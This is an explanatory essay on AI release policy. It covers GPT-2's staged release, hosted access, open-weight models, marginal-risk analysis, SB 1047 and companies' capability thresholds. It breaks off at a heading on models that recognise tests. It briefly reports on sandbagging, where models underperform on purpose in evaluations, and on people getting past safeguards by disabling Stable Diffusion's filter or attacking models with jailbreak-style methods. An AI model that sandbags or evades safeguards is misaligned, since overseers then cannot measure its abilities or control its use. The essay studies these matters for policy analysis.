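In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling published their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which matched the original's perplexity on most tests. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the computing at about $50,000, the same as Howard's estimate. They justified publishing on the grounds that many others could do the same, and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. They had tried and failed to reach GPT-2's developers about technical details, whereas OpenAI had sought Leahy out.

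OpenAI had persuaded one person who replicated GPT-2 not to release the copy, but the next copy was published, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. OpenAI's nine-month delay therefore kept the full model's abilities from the public for about six months.

### GPT-3 and the interface

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 the company offered it only through hosted access, at first only to approved customers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would pay for research. Hosting would let smaller organisations use a model that was too large for most to run themselves. The company could also respond to misuse, whereas with an open model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

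Customers who wanted to build a product on GPT-3 had to pass a review. OpenAI asked who the users would be, how the customer would handle misuse, and how open-ended the product was. A tool that let people generate any amount of text on any subject posed a greater risk than one with a narrow purpose. In Shevlane's example, OpenAI would probably have allowed a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, but it wanted to keep customers from building one that would talk about anything. OpenAI set these rules and could change them, and in November 2022 it released a general chatbot of its own, ChatGPT.

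OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to move to hosted access in 2020, so the decision is weak evidence of how much it would have sacrificed for safety. Outside researchers lost the ability to download the model and examine it, which they had with GPT-2. Tens of thousands of people applied to OpenAI's academic programme, which started with very few places.

### Shevlane's case for structured access

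Shevlane's 2022 argument for structured access drew partly on this contrast. He classed GPT-2's staged release as "selective disclosure", a choice about which information to publish. OpenAI had held back the more dangerous versions, but those were also the more useful ones, since a smaller model is worse at everything. This made model size a crude way to separate good uses from bad. A developer that does not want its hosted model to diagnose patients can refuse customers who intend to use it that way, without having to remove medicine from the training data.

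He compared this with laboratories that make DNA to order. Their customers don't need to own the machine, and the laboratories screen each order so that they can supply harmless sequences to researchers and refuse dangerous ones to would-be poisoners.

Shevlane also proposed ways to recover some of what researchers lose. A scientist studying a model's internal workings could send an analysis program to the developer, which would run it and return the results. A shared service could host models for universities and small laboratories that could not afford to run their own, with expert staff deciding who could use which models. These proposals would address the complaint about lost research only if developers carried them out, and developers have little commercial reason to let critics examine the inner workings of their models.

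Shevlane answered the fear that hosting would concentrate power by arguing that giving everyone a technology does not always make them more equal. Handcuffs are cheap and anyone can buy them, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal right to use them. An employee with a free copy of workplace surveillance software cannot install it on the boss's computer. The argument is a good one for surveillance but weaker for a general-purpose language model, which a small company can use to do work that once needed a large staff.

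### Open copies and Stable Diffusion

Structured access also works only while nobody publishes a comparable model. Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2, co-founded EleutherAI, according to the Improve the News Foundation's *Connor Leahy*. The collective set out to build open models in the style of GPT-3. It published GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, in March 2021, GPT-J, with 6 billion, that June, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, in February 2022. In May 2022 Meta offered OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model, to researchers who applied for it. In July BigScience, an international collaboration, published BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that anyone could download under a licence that banned certain uses.

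Outsiders took six months to publish a model of GPT-2's size and about two years to publish one of GPT-3's. The open-weight lag, the time by which the best open models trail the best closed ones, had grown because training had become so expensive, and this gave OpenAI more time than any agreement among researchers had. Comparing models by size also understates the lag, since BLOOM and OPT matched GPT-3's size but did worse on many tasks.

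Image generators were much cheaper to run. OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted service with a waiting list and filters on what users could request. Stability AI had always meant to publish the weights of Stable Diffusion, so when they leaked after 12 days of hosting, the company mainly lost a short period of observation. The model could run on a good home computer, and users could switch off the filter for sexual images by editing the code. After that, people could use Stable Diffusion to make images that DALL-E 2's restrictions blocked.

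Three months before the leak, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) at Stanford University had proposed a review board in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release*. The board would develop shared norms and coordinate the release of models, data and code to outside researchers. It could reduce the unilateralist's curse, but it would need the consent of the developers most eager to publish, who had the least reason to join. The leading companies continued to make their own decisions about release.

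### How the lessons look now

In August 2019 OpenAI expected staged release and sharing with partners to become a foundation of responsible publication. Shevlane was less confident in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis with a chapter on GPT-2, which described the existing research field as an insecure basis for new forms of control. Events confirmed this view. OpenAI hoped scientists would adopt its norms, but their profession rewards publication, and OpenAI stopped depending on their cooperation when it moved to hosting its models.

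In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) still defended the move to hosted access, describing how it and Microsoft had found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and cut them off. OpenAI had a commercial interest in hosted access, and it did not say how much the cutoff hindered the hackers. But supporters of hosted access had predicted this use in 2020, and OpenAI could not have done the same with GPT-2.

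*Staged release*, a later online post, observes that the term "staged release" has become vaguer. For GPT-2 it meant publishing weaker models before the strongest. Developers now often use it to mean gradually giving more people access to a single hosted model. The newer approach corrects two faults of the 2019 experiment, because the evidence comes from the same model that more people will be given access to, and the developer can reverse each step.

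Five years later, Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, drew a comparison with financial traders, who may be right about what will happen but still have little chance of getting the timing right (quoted in Willison 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By then, Willison noted, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20, some 2,500 times less than the Brown students' estimate. Clark had also come to see a political downside to early warnings. In *GPT2 five years on*, he wrote that people who raise an army to save the future also create one that fights for its rights in the present. He remained confident in one recommendation from the original announcement, that governments should measure for themselves what AI systems can do and how they are spreading. That recommendation had attracted far less attention than the decision to withhold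 the model.

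## 2023 and 2024: the dispute over downloadable weights and the test of marginal risk

In February 2023, Meta offered researchers a family of language models called LLaMA. It approved applicants case by case and let them download the weights. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. For the next two years, the argument over release was mostly about models like LLaMA, which people could run and change on their own machines.

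### LLaMA and Llama 2

LLaMA, whose largest version had 65 billion parameters, matched or beat GPT-3 in standard tests, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. A Meta spokesperson said some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that the company still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the leak had produced the worst outcome, because most of the public still had no legitimate access while any malicious person who looked for the model could get it.

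Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Meta that June in a letter from the U.S. Senate (2023). They accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they thought the company should have expected the leak, and they found no sign in Meta's release paper that it had considered the consequences. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note in which a scammer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, but LLaMA wrote it.

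Six weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 to everyone, free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model, far too many to vet carefully. This time the company described safety tests by its own staff and outsiders, and published a guide for developers. The licence required any company with at least 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, interpreted this condition as a way to shut out competitors. Meta could afford to give the model away because it made its money from advertising. According to the senators, its chief AI scientist had also said that open models were key to its commercial success.

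### Sutskever's reversal

OpenAI, by contrast, became less open. It had published a paper on how it built GPT-3, but when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, less than two weeks after the LLaMA leak, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or training methods.

When asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and co-founder, replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," according to Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. Sutskever expected AI to become extremely powerful and, at some point, easy to use for great harm. He thought publishing it would then make no sense, and predicted that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

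He also said that competition was still a more important reason than safety, because GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build and many others wanted to build the same thing. He told Fortune (2023) much the same. His statement is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's leaders had changed their minds about openness in the long run, but weak evidence that they thought GPT-4 itself was too dangerous to describe.

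Critics accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding purpose. Elon Musk said he had chosen the name because the company was meant to be an open-source, non-profit counterweight to Google (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*). Other critics complained that people who do not know what data a model was trained on cannot easily tell where it will fail. Sutskever agreed that wider study would teach people more about the models, and pointed out that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access.

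OpenAI had now confirmed Bostrom's doubts about promises of openness that a developer can withdraw. Sutskever's prediction proved less accurate, since openness still had many defenders a few years later and OpenAI itself published the weights of two language models in August 2025.

### The case against opening the most capable models

A group led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, made the fullest case for restriction. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far. But they were concerned about models that might arrive soon and could help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They argued that for some of these models, the harm from opening the weights could outweigh the benefits.

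Seger and colleagues argued mainly that open-source software is a poor guide to open AI models. Programmers can often fix a bug in published code quickly, and anyone can share the fix, so openness tends to help defenders more than attackers. Fixing a flaw in a model can take long research that may not succeed, and nobody can make users install the improved version. Further training can also remove an open model's safeguards. They concluded that openness would increasingly favour attackers as models became more capable.

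Seger and colleagues gave the example of researchers who had used open models to develop an attack that also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude, which they said showed that opening one model can expose the weaknesses of others. Supporters of openness cited the same research as a benefit of open models, because without them the researchers might have missed a flaw that malicious people could also have found.

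Seger and colleagues suggested other ways to get the benefits of openness. Developers could give researchers and auditors structured access, release models in stages, and let the public help decide how AI is built and used. Where the stakes were high enough, the group wanted governments to enforce safety measures through liability, licences or fines. They admitted that the alternatives had shortcomings. Most need the cooperation of companies that may not want outsiders examining their products, which is partly why the group wanted governments involved.

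The case rested heavily on a forecast. In 2023 the group judged that existing models probably lacked the ability needed for the most extreme risks, but advised developers to assume that the next generation might have it. The group cited a warning from Anthropic that models could give serious help with biological misuse in two or three years. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached such a level. The forecast was therefore reasonable, though a company's precautions do not prove that a model is dangerous.

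Their recommendation also allowed developers to publish a model's weights later. They wrote that some models would be too risky to open "at least initially", but might become safe to open once society had better defences.

### The case for openness

Meta argued that openness is safer because thousands of outsiders can test a model and report its problems. It also expected cheaper access to help small companies and researchers who could not train such a model themselves.

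In 2019, Jeremy Howard was unsure whether OpenAI should release GPT-2. By 2023, he firmly opposed proposals for governments to license the development of advanced models. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), he was mainly worried about power. He argued that a hosted service gives the public narrow, filtered access to a model, while the company's staff can use all of it. If AI became as powerful as the advocates of licensing feared, a handful of companies could become more powerful than any state.

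Howard also doubted that restriction would work. A government or large company could train its own model for perhaps $100 million, and others could steal one. Stopping people from training models together over the internet would require surveillance of personal computers. He preferred to regulate how people use AI. The law could punish those who do harm, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and tighten security at places such as chemical laboratories.

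Howard's worry about power is serious, and Seger and colleagues listed the distribution of control among the benefits of openness. His remedy is weaker against the worst cases, because the threat of prison may deter a fraudster but will do little to stop someone willing to die in an attack. Howard also argued that most people are good and would use powerful models to protect others. Their numbers would help where defence is easy, but much less in the fields that worried Bostrom, where attack is easier.

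Falling training costs complicated the case for restriction. Seger and colleagues cited estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and that training an equally capable model would have cost about $450,000 by September 2022. Withholding the weights of such a model would therefore delay access only until many others could afford to train one, and the value of that delay would depend on how defenders used it.

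### Marginal risk, step by step

By early 2024 the two camps were often answering different questions. One pointed out that a model could explain how to do something dangerous, and the other replied that a search engine could too. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that both ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. Most of the group were academics, but some worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

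They adapted a method from computer security and divided it into six steps. One of their examples was Julian Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, in which criminals send scam emails written for a particular victim.

| Step | Question | Spear phishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Low-skilled criminals plan the scam and have a model write the emails |
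| 2. Existing risk | How much harm happens without open models? | Such scams already succeed, but Hazell did not estimate the total harm |
| 3. Existing defences | What stops the harm now? | Email services and operating systems block many scams, whoever wrote them |
| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | Hazell did not test whether the new emails get past these defences |
| 5. Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | AI can help detect scams, but how much remained unclear |
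| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | That writing is a large part of the cost of a scam, for example, and that current defences will fail |

An example with invented numbers shows why the later steps matter. A gang sends 10,000 emails a month, filters stop 90% of them, and one in 100 of the people who receive the rest pays. The gang has 10 victims a month. With an open model it can write 100,000 emails for the same money, and if nothing else changes it will have 100 victims. But if the filters adapt to the larger campaign and stop 98% of it, there will be only 20. If the gang can collect money from at most 15 people a month, there will be 15. The emails are equally good in all three cases, but the model's marginal risk ranges from 5 to 90 extra victims a month.

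The answer also depends on what the gang could do without open weights. If it could reach 80 victims by using a hosted model through false accounts, opening the weights would add only 20. Kapoor and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to examine how well the safeguards on hosted models work before assuming that closed models are safer.

The senators' example of a note from a supposed son looks less alarming by this method, since scammers have always been able to write one themselves. The senators would need to show that the effort of writing such notes had been limiting scammers.

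Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse. Only one, on sexual images of children, covered all six steps. They then assessed two kinds of misuse themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automatic discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photo editing had long made such images possible, but open image generators let people without any skill make them on a phone, and victims had few good defences.

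So the method did not always favour openness, and it made its assumptions easy to check later. Its reassuring conclusion about software flaws depended on two assumptions, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both were in doubt by 2026, when AI had become much better at finding flaws.

### Where marginal risk can mislead

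If regulators allow any release that raises the risk of some harm by no more than 10% over what is already available, ten releases could raise the risk to about 2.6 times its starting level, even though each one passed the test. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem and contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers often do not say which baseline they are using.

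A moving baseline also lets developers use one another's releases to justify their own. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies referred in some way to the risk of their models relative to competitors'. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

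Williams and colleagues thought this last judgement would be very hard to make. A company struggles to measure its own model's abilities and knows less about a rival's. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless model adds harm even if the first is just as careless. They found it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

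The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The careful developer may then lose business without making anyone much safer. But a government can restrain all developers at once, so it has more reason to consider the total risk. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* similarly argues that "everyone else is doing it" is seldom an acceptable excuse for endangering people, and that developers should coordinate to avoid the danger.

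The most common mistake was to treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse, and it was easy to misreport this as a finding that the risk was low. Even in 2026, Tse and colleagues left loss of human control over AI off their list of risks from open weights, because they had seen no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They promised to add it if such evidence appeared, but if the risk becomes visible only in a rare disaster, the evidence could come too late.

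Much of the dispute was therefore about who had the burden of proof. Seger and colleagues wanted a rigorous risk assessment before a developer opened a highly capable model, while Kapoor and colleagues wanted governments to justify any rule that placed a heavy burden on open developers. In the earlier two-period example, the best choice at a 5% chance of danger was different from the best choice at 15%, and if we cannot tell from the evidence which chance is right, the side with the burden of proof loses.

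Kapoor and colleagues had anticipated several of these objections. They wrote that a study could be incomplete without being wrong, and that risks would change as models and defences did. Their method was not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it did not weigh the benefits against the risks and could not account for dangers nobody had thought of. They asked governments to fund research independent of the developers. They also allowed more than one baseline, so a researcher could avoid the problem of small additions by comparing every new model with the world before language models. But they did not require a fixed baseline, and the companies that later adopted the idea often chose a moving one.

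### The first biological studies

Biological weapons were the most feared misuse, and early research on this risk had the weakness that Kapoor and colleagues described. A 2023 study led by Anjali Gopal argued that future open models could give untrained people access to pandemic viruses, but it did not compare a model's help with what people could find on the internet. Two studies in January 2024 added that comparison by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than without it.

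At RAND, an American research institute, Christopher Mouton and colleagues asked teams role-playing as attackers to plan a biological attack. The main comparison had twelve teams of three people. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Experts then scored how workable each plan was. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model.

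OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4. The biologists received a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts scored the answers out of 10. Average accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

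Both studies were too small to rule out a moderate effect. If scores typically varied by about 2 points between people, two groups of 25 would have to differ by roughly 1.1 points for the result to be statistically significant, so an improvement of 0.88 could be real and still fall short. RAND's comparison was even weaker because it had only four teams without a model.

The studies also tested planning and knowledge but not laboratory work, so they could overstate or understate the risk. A better plan may be of little use to someone who lacks the skill to carry it out, and Kapoor and colleagues noted that information may not be the main obstacle to an attack. But a model might help with practical problems that a written test does not cover.

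The results nonetheless changed the debate. Supporters of openness could now cite controlled experiments in which a leading model added little to what people could find online, and Kapoor and colleagues cited both studies a month later. People worried about release could no longer easily argue that a model was dangerous because it could repeat alarming facts. However, the findings applied to 2023 models, and later trials tested much stronger ones.

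### The NTIA report

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report on 30 July 2024. The agency advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to watch for signs that restrictions had become necessary.

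The NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to conclude that they would never be needed. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with warning signs defined in advance, and be ready to act, possibly by limiting access to future models.

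Unlike Arrow and Fisher's planner, the government would learn while developers continued to publish, so each new model would be permanently public before the government knew whether it should have been released. A week before the report appeared, Meta had released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model yet. The NTIA's advice made sense if the next few models were unlikely to be very dangerous and the government would quickly notice when that changed. It also depended on continued interest from the White House, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had led to the report.

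### California's SB 1047

California came closer to a binding rule. State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Developers of open models could not have met some of its early requirements, though the bill did not ban open weights.

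The first was a shutdown switch. Before training a large model, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely, and no developer can shut down copies on other people's computers. The second was responsibility for modified versions. Wiener announced in June that developers would not be liable for a version that someone else had retrained with more than 25% of the computing used for the original. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, replied that much less retraining was enough to change a model. A modified version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 gave entirely different answers about Taiwan and Xinjiang after retraining for about 0.03% of the original training time. Under the 25% threshold, the original developer would have remained responsible for that version.

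Howard wanted the law to distinguish between releasing a model's weights and deploying the model, which means running it as part of a working system. He argued that weights are a list of numbers that does no harm until somebody uses it, so the law should regulate only deployment. This would have fully protected open developers, but it would have left nobody to regulate in the hardest case, when an anonymous criminal or a foreign government deploys the model. The developer is then the last person the law can reach, and it can do so only before release.

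Legislators amended the bill over the summer. The amended shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, and the developer's responsibility ended once someone else had spent more than $10 million and used a large amount of computing to retrain the model. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model of the time, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, well below the threshold.

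The bill would still have required developers of larger open models to take reasonable care over how others might modify them, much as Seger and colleagues had recommended. Meta and many investors and academics opposed it, and some warned that it would discourage companies from publishing weights at all. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technology behind modern AI, supported it.

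The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main objection, which had little to do with open weights, was that the bill selected models by their cost and size, although a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and took no account of whether they were used in high-risk settings. American developers remained free to publish the weights of any model they could train.

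## 2023 to 2026: capability thresholds, and why tests leave doubt about new abilities

In July 2024, the NTIA advised the American government to define warning signs in advance and act if they appeared. The leading AI companies were already trying this with their own models. They described abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release in the usual way, tested new models for them, and promised stronger safeguards for any model that had them. This plan depends on tests that clearly show whether a model has such an ability, but the tests were inconclusive in 2025, when models first came close to the thresholds for biological weapons.

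### Promises made in advance

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises to strengthen safeguards or withhold the model. Because the promise is conditional, a company can make it without knowing when a dangerous model will arrive. People who disagree about the date can support the same promise, since those who think the ability is decades away expect the promise to require little until then.

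Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would set their own thresholds and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

To set a capability threshold, a company starts with a threat, such as a biological attack by someone who could not have made the weapon alone. It works out what a model would have to do to make that attack much more likely, and this becomes the threshold. Companies cannot test for it directly because they will not ask volunteers to make a weapon. Staff use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory problems, and choose a score that suggests the threshold may be close. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), automated tests come first,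 and slower studies by experts can follow if the results leave doubt. A group of senior staff then weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

The three companies' lower thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are similar.

| Company and version | The model can... | The company then... |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | keeps its "ASL-3" protections or better ones |
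| OpenAI, April 2025 ("High") | meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats | requires strong safeguards before release |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | help people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | requires a written safety case before general release |

OpenAI compares the model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for the next threshold up, which covers new kinds of weapon. Both baselines are fixed, which avoids the problem of many small increases in risk.

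OpenAI also has a higher level, "Critical". In biology, a model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

### Looser promises and fuller reports

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the July 2026 version as current at the start of December. The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023, and the stricter ASL-3 was for more dangerous ones. Until October 2024, the company's staff relied on tests chosen beforehand. A revision that month set a stricter standard, requiring them to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, but it also extended the time allowed between full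 rounds of testing from three months to six.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security part of its ASL-3 standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the safeguards, and that a few employees who might steal the model added little. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it first used the standard.

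The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped language describing its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risks acceptable. It also turned some demanding requirements, such as protecting weights from theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The earlier two-period example has the same problem, because waiting loses its value once a rival is likely to release.

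Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old commitment was weaker than it looked. A footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The commitment also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean expensive safeguards or a pause. They disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, because they preferred honesty about limits to promises a company would not keep. They still thought that a report calling the risk unacceptable would alarm governments much less than a company stopping work.

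Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers its public models and the riskiest internal ones and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It has promised that if it has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. It has also promised to match its competitors' safeguards if they all have strong ones. It said it might pause in other circumstances too, and in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

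OpenAI made the main revision to its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Under the new framework, it can release a model with High capability if safeguards reduce the risk enough. This change is smaller than it sounds, because the old risk rating also took safeguards into account. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, which was a clearer loosening, and left political manipulation to its ordinary usage rules.

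OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on such a rewrite in August 2026, but by then the company had already concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, the kind of ability that OpenAI had just stopped tracking. It also extended some safety reviews to models that Google uses only internally. Google says its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

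Some thresholds have also been hard to define. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress as a sign that AI is dramatically speeding up AI research. If a year of ordinary progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing, a year at twice the rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). In July 2026, Anthropic decided that the threshold is not met if progress stays steady but would have slowed without AI, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. After revising the definition twice in four months, the company acknowledged that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

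### Acting on a danger they could not rule out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, and it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In one of its trials, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts scored the plans. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. The model clearly helped with planning on paper, but the trial did not establish that any participant could have carried out their plan.

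The new safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material related to weapons. Anthropic also let trusted users apply for exemptions, paid outsiders to look for weaknesses, and tightened the security of the model's weights.

OpenAI reached a similar decision two months later. On 17 July it released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out long tasks for a user, and treated its biological capability as High. The company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. In early 2024, its trial had found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning level for the same kind of risk. Google sets this level below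 the threshold to leave time to prepare.

Within about three months, three competing companies reached much the same conclusion about their best models. This is some evidence that AI's biological knowledge had reached a new level, but it is weaker than three independent findings would be, because the companies used similar tests and had read one another's frameworks.

### Showing danger and showing safety

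A developer can wait for evidence that a model is dangerous before restricting it, or restrict it until there is evidence that it is safe. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic (2026) describes such a case, which it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the results do not establish that the risk is high.

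Which rule is better depends on how much is lost by taking the precaution. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50 units of damage. Strong safeguards would prevent the damage, but the extra computing and refused questions would be a loss of 1 unit, so they are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. Withholding the model would also prevent the damage, but 10 units of benefits would be lost, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20%.

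If the best estimate is 10%, the developer should release the model with safeguards. A developer that waited for proof of danger before adding safeguards would release it without them, while one that required proof of safety before any release would withhold it. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI chose to release a model with safeguards unless they had proof that it was safe without them.

The precaution had fairly small drawbacks. When Anthropic tested an early version of its classifiers, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They added about 24% to the cost of running the model and refused about four more ordinary requests in every thousand. Those refusals matter to a biologist with a legitimate question, and they would have served no purpose if the model was harmless. But leaving the safeguards off a dangerous model could have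 contributed to deaths, and adding them afterwards would not undo an attack.

Developers of open-weight models don't have this middle course and can only publish the weights or withhold them. Withholding sacrifices more than adding safeguards would, so the developer needs a better estimate of the danger. OpenAI's framework treats publishing weights as a new release that may need fresh tests, including tests on versions of the model that its staff have trained further, as a malicious user might.

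The rule of acting whenever danger can't be ruled out stops distinguishing between models once they pass all the easy tests, because a developer then can't rule out danger for any later model either. The rule also persuades few outsiders. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it the evidence to convince other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for doing so.

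### Elicitation and worn-out tests

A test measures what a model did with a particular set of instructions and tools, which may be much less than it could do. Elicitation is the effort to draw out its best performance. In 2024, OpenAI compared results for GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real programming problems. The model solved 2.7% of them with an early, simple set of tools and 28.3% with a later, better set, an improvement that did not require changing its weights.

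A company that tested GPT-4 with the early tools would have underestimated it by a factor of ten, and its users could have found the better tools after the release. OpenAI now treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do. It tests versions that rarely refuse dangerous questions, gives them the best tools available, and repeats tests when methods improve. These tests can't show what a model could do with methods nobody has invented yet, and this limit matters most for models whose weights are already public.

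A model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI suspects this, its framework requires tests that overcome it, or a deliberately high estimate of the model's ability.

Other tests are now too easy. When researchers introduced Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, in August 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of them without help. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all the exercises it attempted, given up to 30 tries at each. After that, the test could no longer distinguish a model slightly better than Opus 4.6 from one far better.

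An easy test can still rule out danger from a weak model, since a model that fails basic biology questions is unlikely to guide anyone through an attack, but it can't show that a strong model is dangerous. That requires harder tests, which take longer to build and run, and models improve in the meantime. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to resolve its doubts about the biological risk from its models, but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

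### Models that recognise a test

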